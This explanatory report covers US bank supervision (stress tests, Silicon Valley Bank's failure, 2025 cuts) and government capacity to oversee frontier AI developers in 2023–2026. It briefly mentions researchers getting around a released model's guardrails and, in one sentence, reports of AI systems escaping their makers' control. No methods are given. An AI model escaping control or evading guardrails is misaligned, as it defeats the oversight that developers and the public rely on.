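Some of supervisors' reluctance to challenge banks may have survived the reforms. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed fired her in 2012. In the recordings, broadcast in 2014, supervisors discussed a Goldman deal that troubled them but were reluctant to press the bank about it. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policies. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding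 who was right.

### Teams for the largest banks

Before the crisis, each Reserve Bank largely judged its own banks, and the Fed rarely compared how banks in different districts, such as Citigroup in New York and Bank of America in North Carolina, handled the same risk. In 2010 the Fed created a central committee to oversee supervision of the largest firms. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who led the Fed's work on bank regulation from 2009 to 2017, describes the system in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026).

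The committee now covers the eight US banks whose failure would do the most damage to global finance. A dedicated team monitors each bank all year. The committee includes senior supervisors from the Reserve Banks and the Board, along with economists and specialists in financial markets. Five smaller committees, with members from all eight teams, coordinate the daily work. An examiner with a vague worry about one bank can therefore discuss it informally with people who know the others before raising it with the bank or asking superiors for a formal decision.

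The Fed also steadily increased its number of supervisors from 2009 to 2016. Tarullo, who helped build the committee system, thinks it is better placed than the Fed's other programs to discover new risks, but says its success is hard to evaluate. Some staff told him that the system had already become rigid before the 2025 cuts.

The Fed does not have the resources to oversee every bank this closely. Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets have smaller dedicated teams. Below that size, a bank has one main contact at its Reserve Bank, plus examiners who visit for particular reviews.

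### The stress test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which banks were solvent, so they avoided all of them. The Treasury and the bank regulators responded with a stress test, which estimates whether a bank would stay solvent in a hypothetical severe recession specified by the regulator. It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system.

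The regulators set two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% and then another 7%. The banks estimated their losses, and more than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists checked the estimates and compared them across banks. At the end of 2010, each bank needed common equity (shareholders' money) equal to at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets.

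The regulators published the results for each bank on May 7, 2009. They estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion, and found that 10 of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Bank of America needed the most, at $33.9 billion. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise, but all of them except GMAC, a car-loan company, raised it from private investors within six months.

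The test is widely credited with calming the markets, though the Treasury's promise probably helped as much as the analysis. The regulators also bargained over the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that they first put Citigroup's shortfall at about $35 billion, then cut it to $5.5 billion after the bank objected, partly by counting pending transactions. The scenario's unemployment rate was slightly below the actual 2009 average of 9.3% but above the 2010 average of 9.6%.

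European regulators had less success with a more lenient stress test. In July 2010 they passed 84 of 91 banks, including the two largest in Ireland. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

### From a recession to a dividend limit

Dodd-Frank required yearly stress tests. The Fed announces a hypothetical recession each winter and uses its own models to estimate the effect on each bank over nine quarters.

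Suppose a bank has $12 billion in common equity and $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 12%. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10% and property prices collapse. The table shows how much the bank would lose on its loans, using made-up loss rates.

| Loans | Amount | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages | $40 billion | 3% | $1.2 billion |
| Commercial property | $30 billion | 8% | $2.4 billion |
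| Credit cards | $20 billion | 18% | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $90 billion | 8% | $7.2 billion |

The bank would still earn money from interest and fees, say $4 billion over the nine quarters. Its capital would therefore fall by $3.2 billion, to $8.8 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stayed the same, its ratio would drop to 8.8%, well above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

The Fed originally also subtracted the bank's planned dividends and share buybacks. If the bank intended to pay out $4.8 billion, its ratio would end at 4%, below the minimum. The Fed could then reject the plan, and the bank would have to cut its payouts by at least $0.5 billion to pass. The Fed could also reject a plan because it distrusted the bank's methods. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan for this reason, although the bank had enough capital.

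Since 2020, the test has set a permanent requirement instead of a yearly pass mark. The Fed takes the fall in the ratio, here 3.2 points, and adds one year of planned dividends. If these are $0.6 billion, or 0.6 points, the bank's "stress capital buffer" is 3.8%, and it must keep a ratio of at least 8.3% (4.5% + 3.8%). The eight largest banks need more. A bank that falls into its buffer can still lend, but the Fed limits what it may pay shareholders. At a ratio of 7%, our bank would have used about a third of its buffer and could pay out no more than 40% of its recent profits.

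Failing a stress test had immediate consequences that shareholders noticed, whereas an examiner's criticism can be vague and a bank can dispute it for years. The largest banks' capital ratios more than doubled between early 2009 and the end of 2014, although new international capital rules also required part of that increase.

### When banks know the questions

A stress test becomes easier to pass when it is repeated. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that a bank's projected losses in one year's test largely predicted its projected losses in the next, even though the Fed had changed the scenario. Other researchers found that tested banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter the Fed used as its starting point and let them fall afterwards, which looks like window dressing.

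A fixed, public stress test can fail badly, as it did for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator published its model in 2001 and did not update the main assumptions as lending changed. By that test, the companies appeared to have enough capital until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

The Fed kept the details of its stress-test models secret, arguing that if every bank knew which assets the models treated leniently, they would all buy those assets and become vulnerable to the same shock. Banks replied that the test had become a binding capital requirement, so the public should be able to comment on it as on any other rule. They also complained that their requirements jumped unpredictably from year to year. Both complaints have some merit, but publishing the models makes the test easier to game.

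The Fed has gradually moved toward the banks' position. A 2018 law exempted banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the stress tests, and the Fed then began testing most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion only every second year. For most banks, it stopped rejecting capital plans over their methods in 2019, and the 2020 formula no longer counted planned buybacks. In December 2024 the Fed said it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios, citing changes in administrative law, but bank trade groups still sued it the next day. Tarullo reports that the Fed has since released both the models and the scenarios.

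### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Researchers studying large banks had no natural experiment like the thrift regulator's move to Dallas, so they needed another way to separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the risks that lead to closer supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used the Fed's district boundaries.

Each Reserve Bank concentrates on the largest banks in its own district. A bank with $40 billion in assets might be the third largest in one district and the fifteenth largest in another, and it gets more attention in the first. Three New York Fed economists confirmed this with records of supervisors' hours. They reported in Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, that the five largest banks in a district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size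 elsewhere.

They then matched these banks with similar ones in other districts that were not among the largest there. The closely supervised banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and steadier profits. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which was equivalent, in its effect on the risk of failure, to an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

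A follow-up described in Liberty Street Economics (2020) looked more closely at downturns, when the economists had found the benefits to be greatest. The version Hirtle and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* that year supports the same conclusions.

The main weakness of this study is that being a big bank in a small district might itself make a bank safer, for example because it faces less competition. Hirtle and colleagues tested several such explanations and their results held, but they acknowledge they could not rule out all of them. They also could not tell which supervisory actions made the difference. Several earlier studies found slower lending growth under tougher examiners, so the finding that safety improved without drawbacks is less certain than the finding that it improved.

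### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and it quadrupled in size within a few years as venture capital flowed into the technology industry. Its customers kept large balances, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the banking industry. SVB invested much of its deposits in long-term government and mortgage bonds.

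The bonds were almost certain to be repaid, but their market value fell when interest rates rose. The portfolio's average duration was 6.2 years, so it lost roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point that rates increased. The Fed raised its main rate by more than four points in 2022. At the end of that year SVB reported $15 billion in equity, but valuing its bonds at market prices would have reduced that to about minus $3 billion. Regulators let all but the largest banks ignore such losses in their capital ratios, so SVB still seemed to have plenty of capital.

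On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on March 10. Regulators closed the bank that day.

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of SVB's failure. In announcing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had missed the extent of the danger and had not made SVB fix the problems they did find, and the loosening of rules and supervision after 2018.

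The 2018 law raised the size at which banks face stricter standards, and the Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. According to the Fed, this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) by at least three years. Fed supervisors spent less time on SVB each year from 2017 to 2019, while the bank grew rapidly. They gave its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, the highest rating every year through the 2021 review.

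The San Francisco Fed started to build a dedicated team for Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021. It asked in March for 12 more people, which would have made 20, but had only 15 by the end of 2022. Supervisors had not prepared earlier partly because senior officials in Washington did not want them to apply the stricter standards ahead of time.

The new team found trouble quickly, but formal action took much longer:

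- In November 2021 the team told SVB that its planning for a cash shortage was inadequate and listed six problems.
- That autumn, supervisors considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. They decided to wait because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before.
- In May 2022 they found serious weaknesses in SVB's board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022 they finally lowered the rating, which normally leads to an agreement requiring the bank to make specific repairs.
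- In December 2022 the team told senior officials that customers had withdrawn $49 billion that year and that SVB might have to sell bonds at a loss.
- In March 2023 the bank failed while the agreement was still a draft.

SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this, and the Fed acknowledged that the pressure's effect on SVB was hard to judge.

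Barr was reviewing the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, so he had some reason to stress the loosening. But Barr became vice chair in July 2022, and the draft agreement then went unfinished for almost seven months under his leadership. *A mea culpa from the Fed*, from the center-right American Action Forum, objects that the Fed played down inflation and its own interest rate increases. Those increases did cause the losses, but they affected every bank, and SVB was far more exposed than most.

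Bankers drew a different lesson. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been assertive about the wrong things. SVB's 31 open warnings partly support this. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data and security, six concerned liquidity, and only one, issued in November 2022, concerned interest rates. But in the warnings about SVB's board and risk management, which bankers might call process, supervisors identified the people who were letting the losses build up.

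Yearly stress tests would probably not have helped. SVB was not due to face its first one until 2024, and the Fed's scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession.

### Tarullo's case that supervision will keep failing

Tarullo argues that weak leadership cannot fully explain failures like this one, because supervisors fell short at SVB and two other large banks over several years, under appointees of both parties. The other two were Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, and First Republic, which failed in May. The FDIC supervised both.

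Tarullo does not think rules could replace supervision. Regulators cannot measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so they set limits on things they can measure, such as capital, and banks adapt. For example, early international rules required no capital for a promise to lend for up to a year, and banks began offering many credit lines that lasted just under a year. Someone inside the bank has to notice such changes. But he gives several reasons why supervisors will periodically miss them or not act.

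The public wants credit in good times and rarely worries about a distant crisis. In 2006 regulators proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties attacked it at a hearing. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many because of these loans.

Banks complain when supervisors are too strict, but outsiders can't tell when supervisors are too lenient, because supervision is confidential and bad loans can take years to fail. Supervisors also struggle to keep up with the banks. Between 1999 and 2024, the combined assets of the five largest banks rose from $2.3 trillion to $13.2 trillion, and their trading became much more complex.

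His most original point is that leaders who want tough supervision can weaken it by giving examiners a list of priorities, as they naturally do. Examiners concentrate on the list because their superiors will judge them by it. An examiner who spends weeks on an unlisted worry risks a rebuff, while one who completed the list has an excuse if the bank fails. Examiners therefore have good reason to neglect the unfamiliar risks that rules don't cover. The lists can also lead them to nag banks about trivial faults.

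Tarullo thinks this explains more than simple capture does. Researchers who studied moves between regulators and banks concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise, not as a reward for leniency. Tarullo's account also fits Beim's interviews, in which employees said they feared their own superiors as well as the banks.

Defenders of supervision can cite studies such as the one by Hirtle and colleagues. Tarullo accepts that supervision usually makes banks safer, and that outsiders see when supervision fails but not the bank failures it prevents. But he doubts that it is strong enough to stop a serious danger at a bank that complies with the rules. Three failures among the 30 largest banks are limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since First Republic might have survived if the other two failures had not frightened its depositors.

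Another reply is that better procedures would fix much of this, and in 2024 GAO recommended a clearer process for escalating concerns. Tarullo supports that but expects little from it, because the Fed criticized itself for similar faults after 2008. He prefers to add an AI model that would flag risks, since career concerns would not influence it, and to keep a written record of how each official responded. He admits this is speculative.

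Tarullo explains convincingly why examiners avoid unfamiliar risks, although his evidence for how they think comes largely from his own conversations with them. He still thinks leadership matters, and expects supervision to fail more often when leaders actively weaken it, as he believes they began to do in 2025.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, told staff in a memo that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026. Banking Dive, which obtained the memo, reported that the Fed hoped to do this mostly through departures, retirements and voluntary buyouts. The division's director and two of his deputies had already left that year. The Fed was aiming for a 10% cut overall.

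The 30% figure applies to the Board's staff in Washington, not to the much larger group of supervisors at the Reserve Banks. The Fed had about 3,700 supervisory staff in total in 2022. But the Board's staff compare banks across districts and help decide ratings, so the cuts affect the central coordination that the Fed built after 2008.

Bowman also issued new principles for examiners, which the Fed published that November. Examiners must focus on "material financial risks" and not give "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation." Rugaber and Sweet (2025) reported in *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision* that banks can self-certify that they have fixed some problems and that the Fed will rely more on other regulators' work.

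Bowman argues that this will make supervision more effective by focusing a smaller staff on the risks that cause failures. The Bank Policy Institute agreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier accused the Fed of "mission creep." SVB's list of warnings gives Bowman's argument some support. In September 2026, she said early results from a new report she had commissioned on SVB's failure supported her call to change how supervisors report problems (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

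Barr, who remained a Fed governor, replied that fewer staff would respond more slowly, find less and be less able to look ahead. The Fed's figures support this. Between 2016 and 2022 its supervisory staff fell by 3% while banks' assets grew by 37%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to oversee. The 2023 review listed a staff shortage among the likely reasons for the failure at SVB.

The instruction to focus on financial risk also has a drawback, because poor management often shows before the losses do, and an examiner who must first prove material harm may act too late. In November 2025 the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank with deficient governance can still count as "well managed" if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory, a standard SVB's August 2022 ratings would have met.

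Examiners may also read the changes as a signal to go easy on banks. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren and five other senators asked Bowman whether the Fed had sidelined some examiners after banks complained to her, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. Even an inaccurate report could make examiners more cautious about challenging banks, because, as Tarullo points out, a supervisor has little influence over a bank if her bosses will not back her.

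Future leaders may find it harder to resist such pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the FDIC and the Comptroller of the Currency as well. Another ruling the same day suggested that the Fed would keep its protection.

Bowman completed a reorganization of the Board's supervision unit in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks*, 2026). In October she announced that the Fed would group its supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). A single leader for each region could speed up decisions like those that stalled over SVB. But the Fed also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, as it did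 in 2018.

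## Government capacity over frontier AI, 2023–2026

The Federal Reserve is cutting its staff of bank supervisors, but the US government has never had such a staff for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. No federal law requires OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to get a license, admit examiners or submit a model for testing before releasing it. A small center in the Commerce Department is the main civilian body that tests their models, and the companies cooperate voluntarily.

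### From safety institute to standards center

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share their safety test results. Days later, during an international summit on AI safety in Britain, the administration announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. Capacity (2025) describes the institute's task as creating measures that businesses could use to test AI systems before launch. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before their release.

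President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending its reporting requirement. The institute remained, but Congress had never written its duties into law, so a commerce secretary could change them with an announcement. Howard Lutnick did so that June, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI. According to FedScoop, the change was a shift away from the word "safety," but the center's main role was about the same.

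NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current mandate under the name it took in 2026. CAISSI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It negotiates voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The last task fits awkwardly with the others because the center has to find dangers in products whose makers it defends from foreign regulators.

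### Claude Mythos and the June order

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. It first gave the model only to a limited group of organizations, to look for weaknesses in their systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the federal government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks after the release, CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

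At about the same time, the center lost its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher picked by the Commerce Department. He lasted four days in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials acted after realizing he had worked there. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, instead reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Either account gives other researchers a reason to hesitate before leaving a developer for a government job.

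Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that committed the government to testing models again. It directed the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with outside partners; an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The order does not authorize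 mandatory licensing or approval.

The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the administration was assigning a new group to do what CAISI already did. There was a reasonable case for bringing in the NSA, which has far more experience with cyberattacks and can use secret intelligence. But CAISI already had working relationships with the developers, and the order gave it no clear part in the new process.

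### Export controls by letter

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more guardrails, to the public in the second week of June. A US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the guardrails, according to press reports cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 12, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

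The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune.

The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep goods away from foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

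On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the letter, ending the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had re-evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal probably left the court little to decide, so developers may not find out whether the legal theory holds until the department uses it again.

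In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to work on the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around a model's guardrails. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that investors would worry that the government could switch off its products.

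The episode showed that the government could get two of the world's most capable models taken offline within hours, but it had much more trouble using its own expertise in the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence. The people arguing over the outcome included the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser to the president and several business leaders. The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with CAISI again playing a minor role.

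An export license is also a poor substitute for a safety rule. The requirement depends on who uses a model, so an American criminal would not have needed a license. It also set no standard for Anthropic to meet, which left the company to negotiate over a letter.

### A testing center that stopped publishing

Three days before the letter to Anthropic, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the June 2 order. The center could still test models and share the results within the government.

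Keeping some results secret is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But publishing was one of the few ways a center without legal power could put pressure on a company, and it let outside researchers check the center's methods. On June 26, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible (Budd 2026). He cited its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those reports had warned American businesses away from the models.

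The halt was not complete, since NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. That fits a policy of holding back results on American models, although the administration has not published such a policy.

Fall resigned in July after less than three months. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run the center.

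On September 29, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the Trump White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were complying.

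The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described it as a task force that would consult companies, consumers and religious groups.

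Control of the center also moved toward the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, Lutnick had asked Kratsios and Cairncross months earlier to help manage it. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

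In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect, because nobody outside can see who approved or changed a finding.

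The vacant top post and the exclusion of experts from decisions resemble the structural deregulation that Freeman and Jacobs describe. But the administration asked Congress for more money for the center and created a second testing process at the NSA. The administration appears to want expertise without giving the experts independence. The center also continues its ordinary technical work. On November 24, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked for public comment on draft guidance about measuring uplift, or how much AI improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

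### What $15 million buys

The center had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. Without the loan, the center would have only its appropriation, which was still $10 million a year in November.

IFP estimated what the center would need to do everything the administration had assigned it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a long list of tasks for the center but did not make them legal duties. IFP sorted the tasks into four groups and estimated the staff needed for each, based on conversations with organizations that test AI and the staffing of similar bodies. It assumed every employee would earn $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied that by about 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, for a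 total of roughly $350,000 a person.

| Cost of a fully equipped center | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Support staff, overhead, contractors and computing | about 32 |
| Total | up to 84 |

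The money in the first four rows would pay for about 150 people at $350,000 each. A minimal version would cost $26 million. It would run basic tests for the most serious risks but do little with industry or other governments.

The estimate is probably low in some respects. IFP acknowledges that a flat salary understates the cost of senior researchers, whom developers pay far more. Its computing allowance works out to roughly $6 million, which may be too little as models take on longer tasks that cost more to test. IFP favors a bigger center, which gave it a reason to estimate high, but it left out work that it thought industry already does well.

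The $84 million would pay for a testing and advisory body without examiners stationed at developers, staff to write binding rules, or enforcement lawyers. It would also be less than half of the $205 million the CFTC received for fiscal 2012, when that agency was struggling to do its job.

The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the minimal estimate, but prepared the request before Mythos. A House bill would authorize up to $20 million. Commerce could find more money without Congress, because NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion and roughly 70% of it is flexible. The full $84 million would take about 11% of the flexible part, leaving less for other laboratories.

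### Britain's larger institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two figures are consistent because Transformer counted the $5 million from the loan and the Associated Press did not. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, about what IFP would spend on a fully equipped American center. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

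UK AISI has no power to regulate either. Developers give it access voluntarily, and the largest ones are American. Still, it seems to get more out of voluntary access than CAISI does. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported problems in confidence.

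The British institute also has better connections inside its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its findings therefore reach people who can act on them, whereas CAISI's findings often did not in June.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials legal power. Its AI Act puts duties on anyone who sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk," and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

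These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, require changes, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

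Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

The European Commission said in 2025 that the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff. Only some of them work on the safety of the most capable models, because the office also funds research, promotes the use of AI in Europe and helps apply the rest of the AI Act. It must recruit within EU pay scales, far from the companies it oversees, most of which are in California. Its powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of whether its staff can use them well.

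### The California and New York laws

With no federal law, American states wrote their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Both laws use the 10²⁶-operation threshold from Biden's revoked order and put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

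| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

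Under the California law, a large developer must publish a plan explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must follow the plan and publish a report on each new frontier model at release. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise rarely hear about. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

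The developer decides what goes in the plan. California can punish a company that breaks its own commitments or misleads the public, but it cannot reject a plan as too weak or stop a release. The maximum fine is trivial for a company such as Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. Disclosure may have more effect, because journalists, customers and employees can hold the company to a published plan.

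California's attorney general can sue only after someone finds a breach, and the state's AI law provides no examiners to look for one. The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. Federal opposition adds to the uncertainty because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

New York may do more checking than California. Its new office can write regulations, must publish a report each year, and is part of a department that already employs examiners to supervise banks and insurers. Those examiners know how to question a company's managers and test its controls, but the department will have to hire people who can judge an AI model.

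## What the earlier cases share and how frontier AI differs

The table compares the earlier rebuilding efforts. Years are counted from the disaster until the main repairs were working, and deciding when they were working took some judgment in every row.

| Industry | What the regulator lost or lacked | Disaster | Years until capacity returned | Main tool | What later weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
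| US savings and loans | Supervisors in the Dallas district | Thrift failures from 1984 | 2 for examiners, 5 for money to close thrifts | Borrowed examiners, then public money and capital triggers | Late recording of losses; a regulator dependent on fees from firms that could leave it |
| US airline inspection | 15% of inspector positions | ValuJet crash, 1996 | 2, with gaps | Checks on airlines' own safety systems | Vacancies, turnover and poor staffing models |
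| Aircraft certification | Knowledge of Boeing's designs | 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | 3 | FAA control over who joins Boeing's approval unit | Continued pressure on unit members |
| US electricity | Peer pressure behind voluntary standards | 2003 blackout | 4 | Private standards body under FERC | Slow industry votes and wide exemptions |
| US offshore drilling | Inspectors, and priority for safety | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Under 1 for rules; inspectors still uncertified after almost 6 | New rules and a separate safety bureau | Looser rules in 2019, merger in 2026 |
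| British finance | Close supervision of large banks | Northern Rock, 2007, and the 2008 rescues | 2 for closer supervision, 6 for new regulators | Split regulator; named executives answerable | Proposals since 2025 to lighten the rules on executives |
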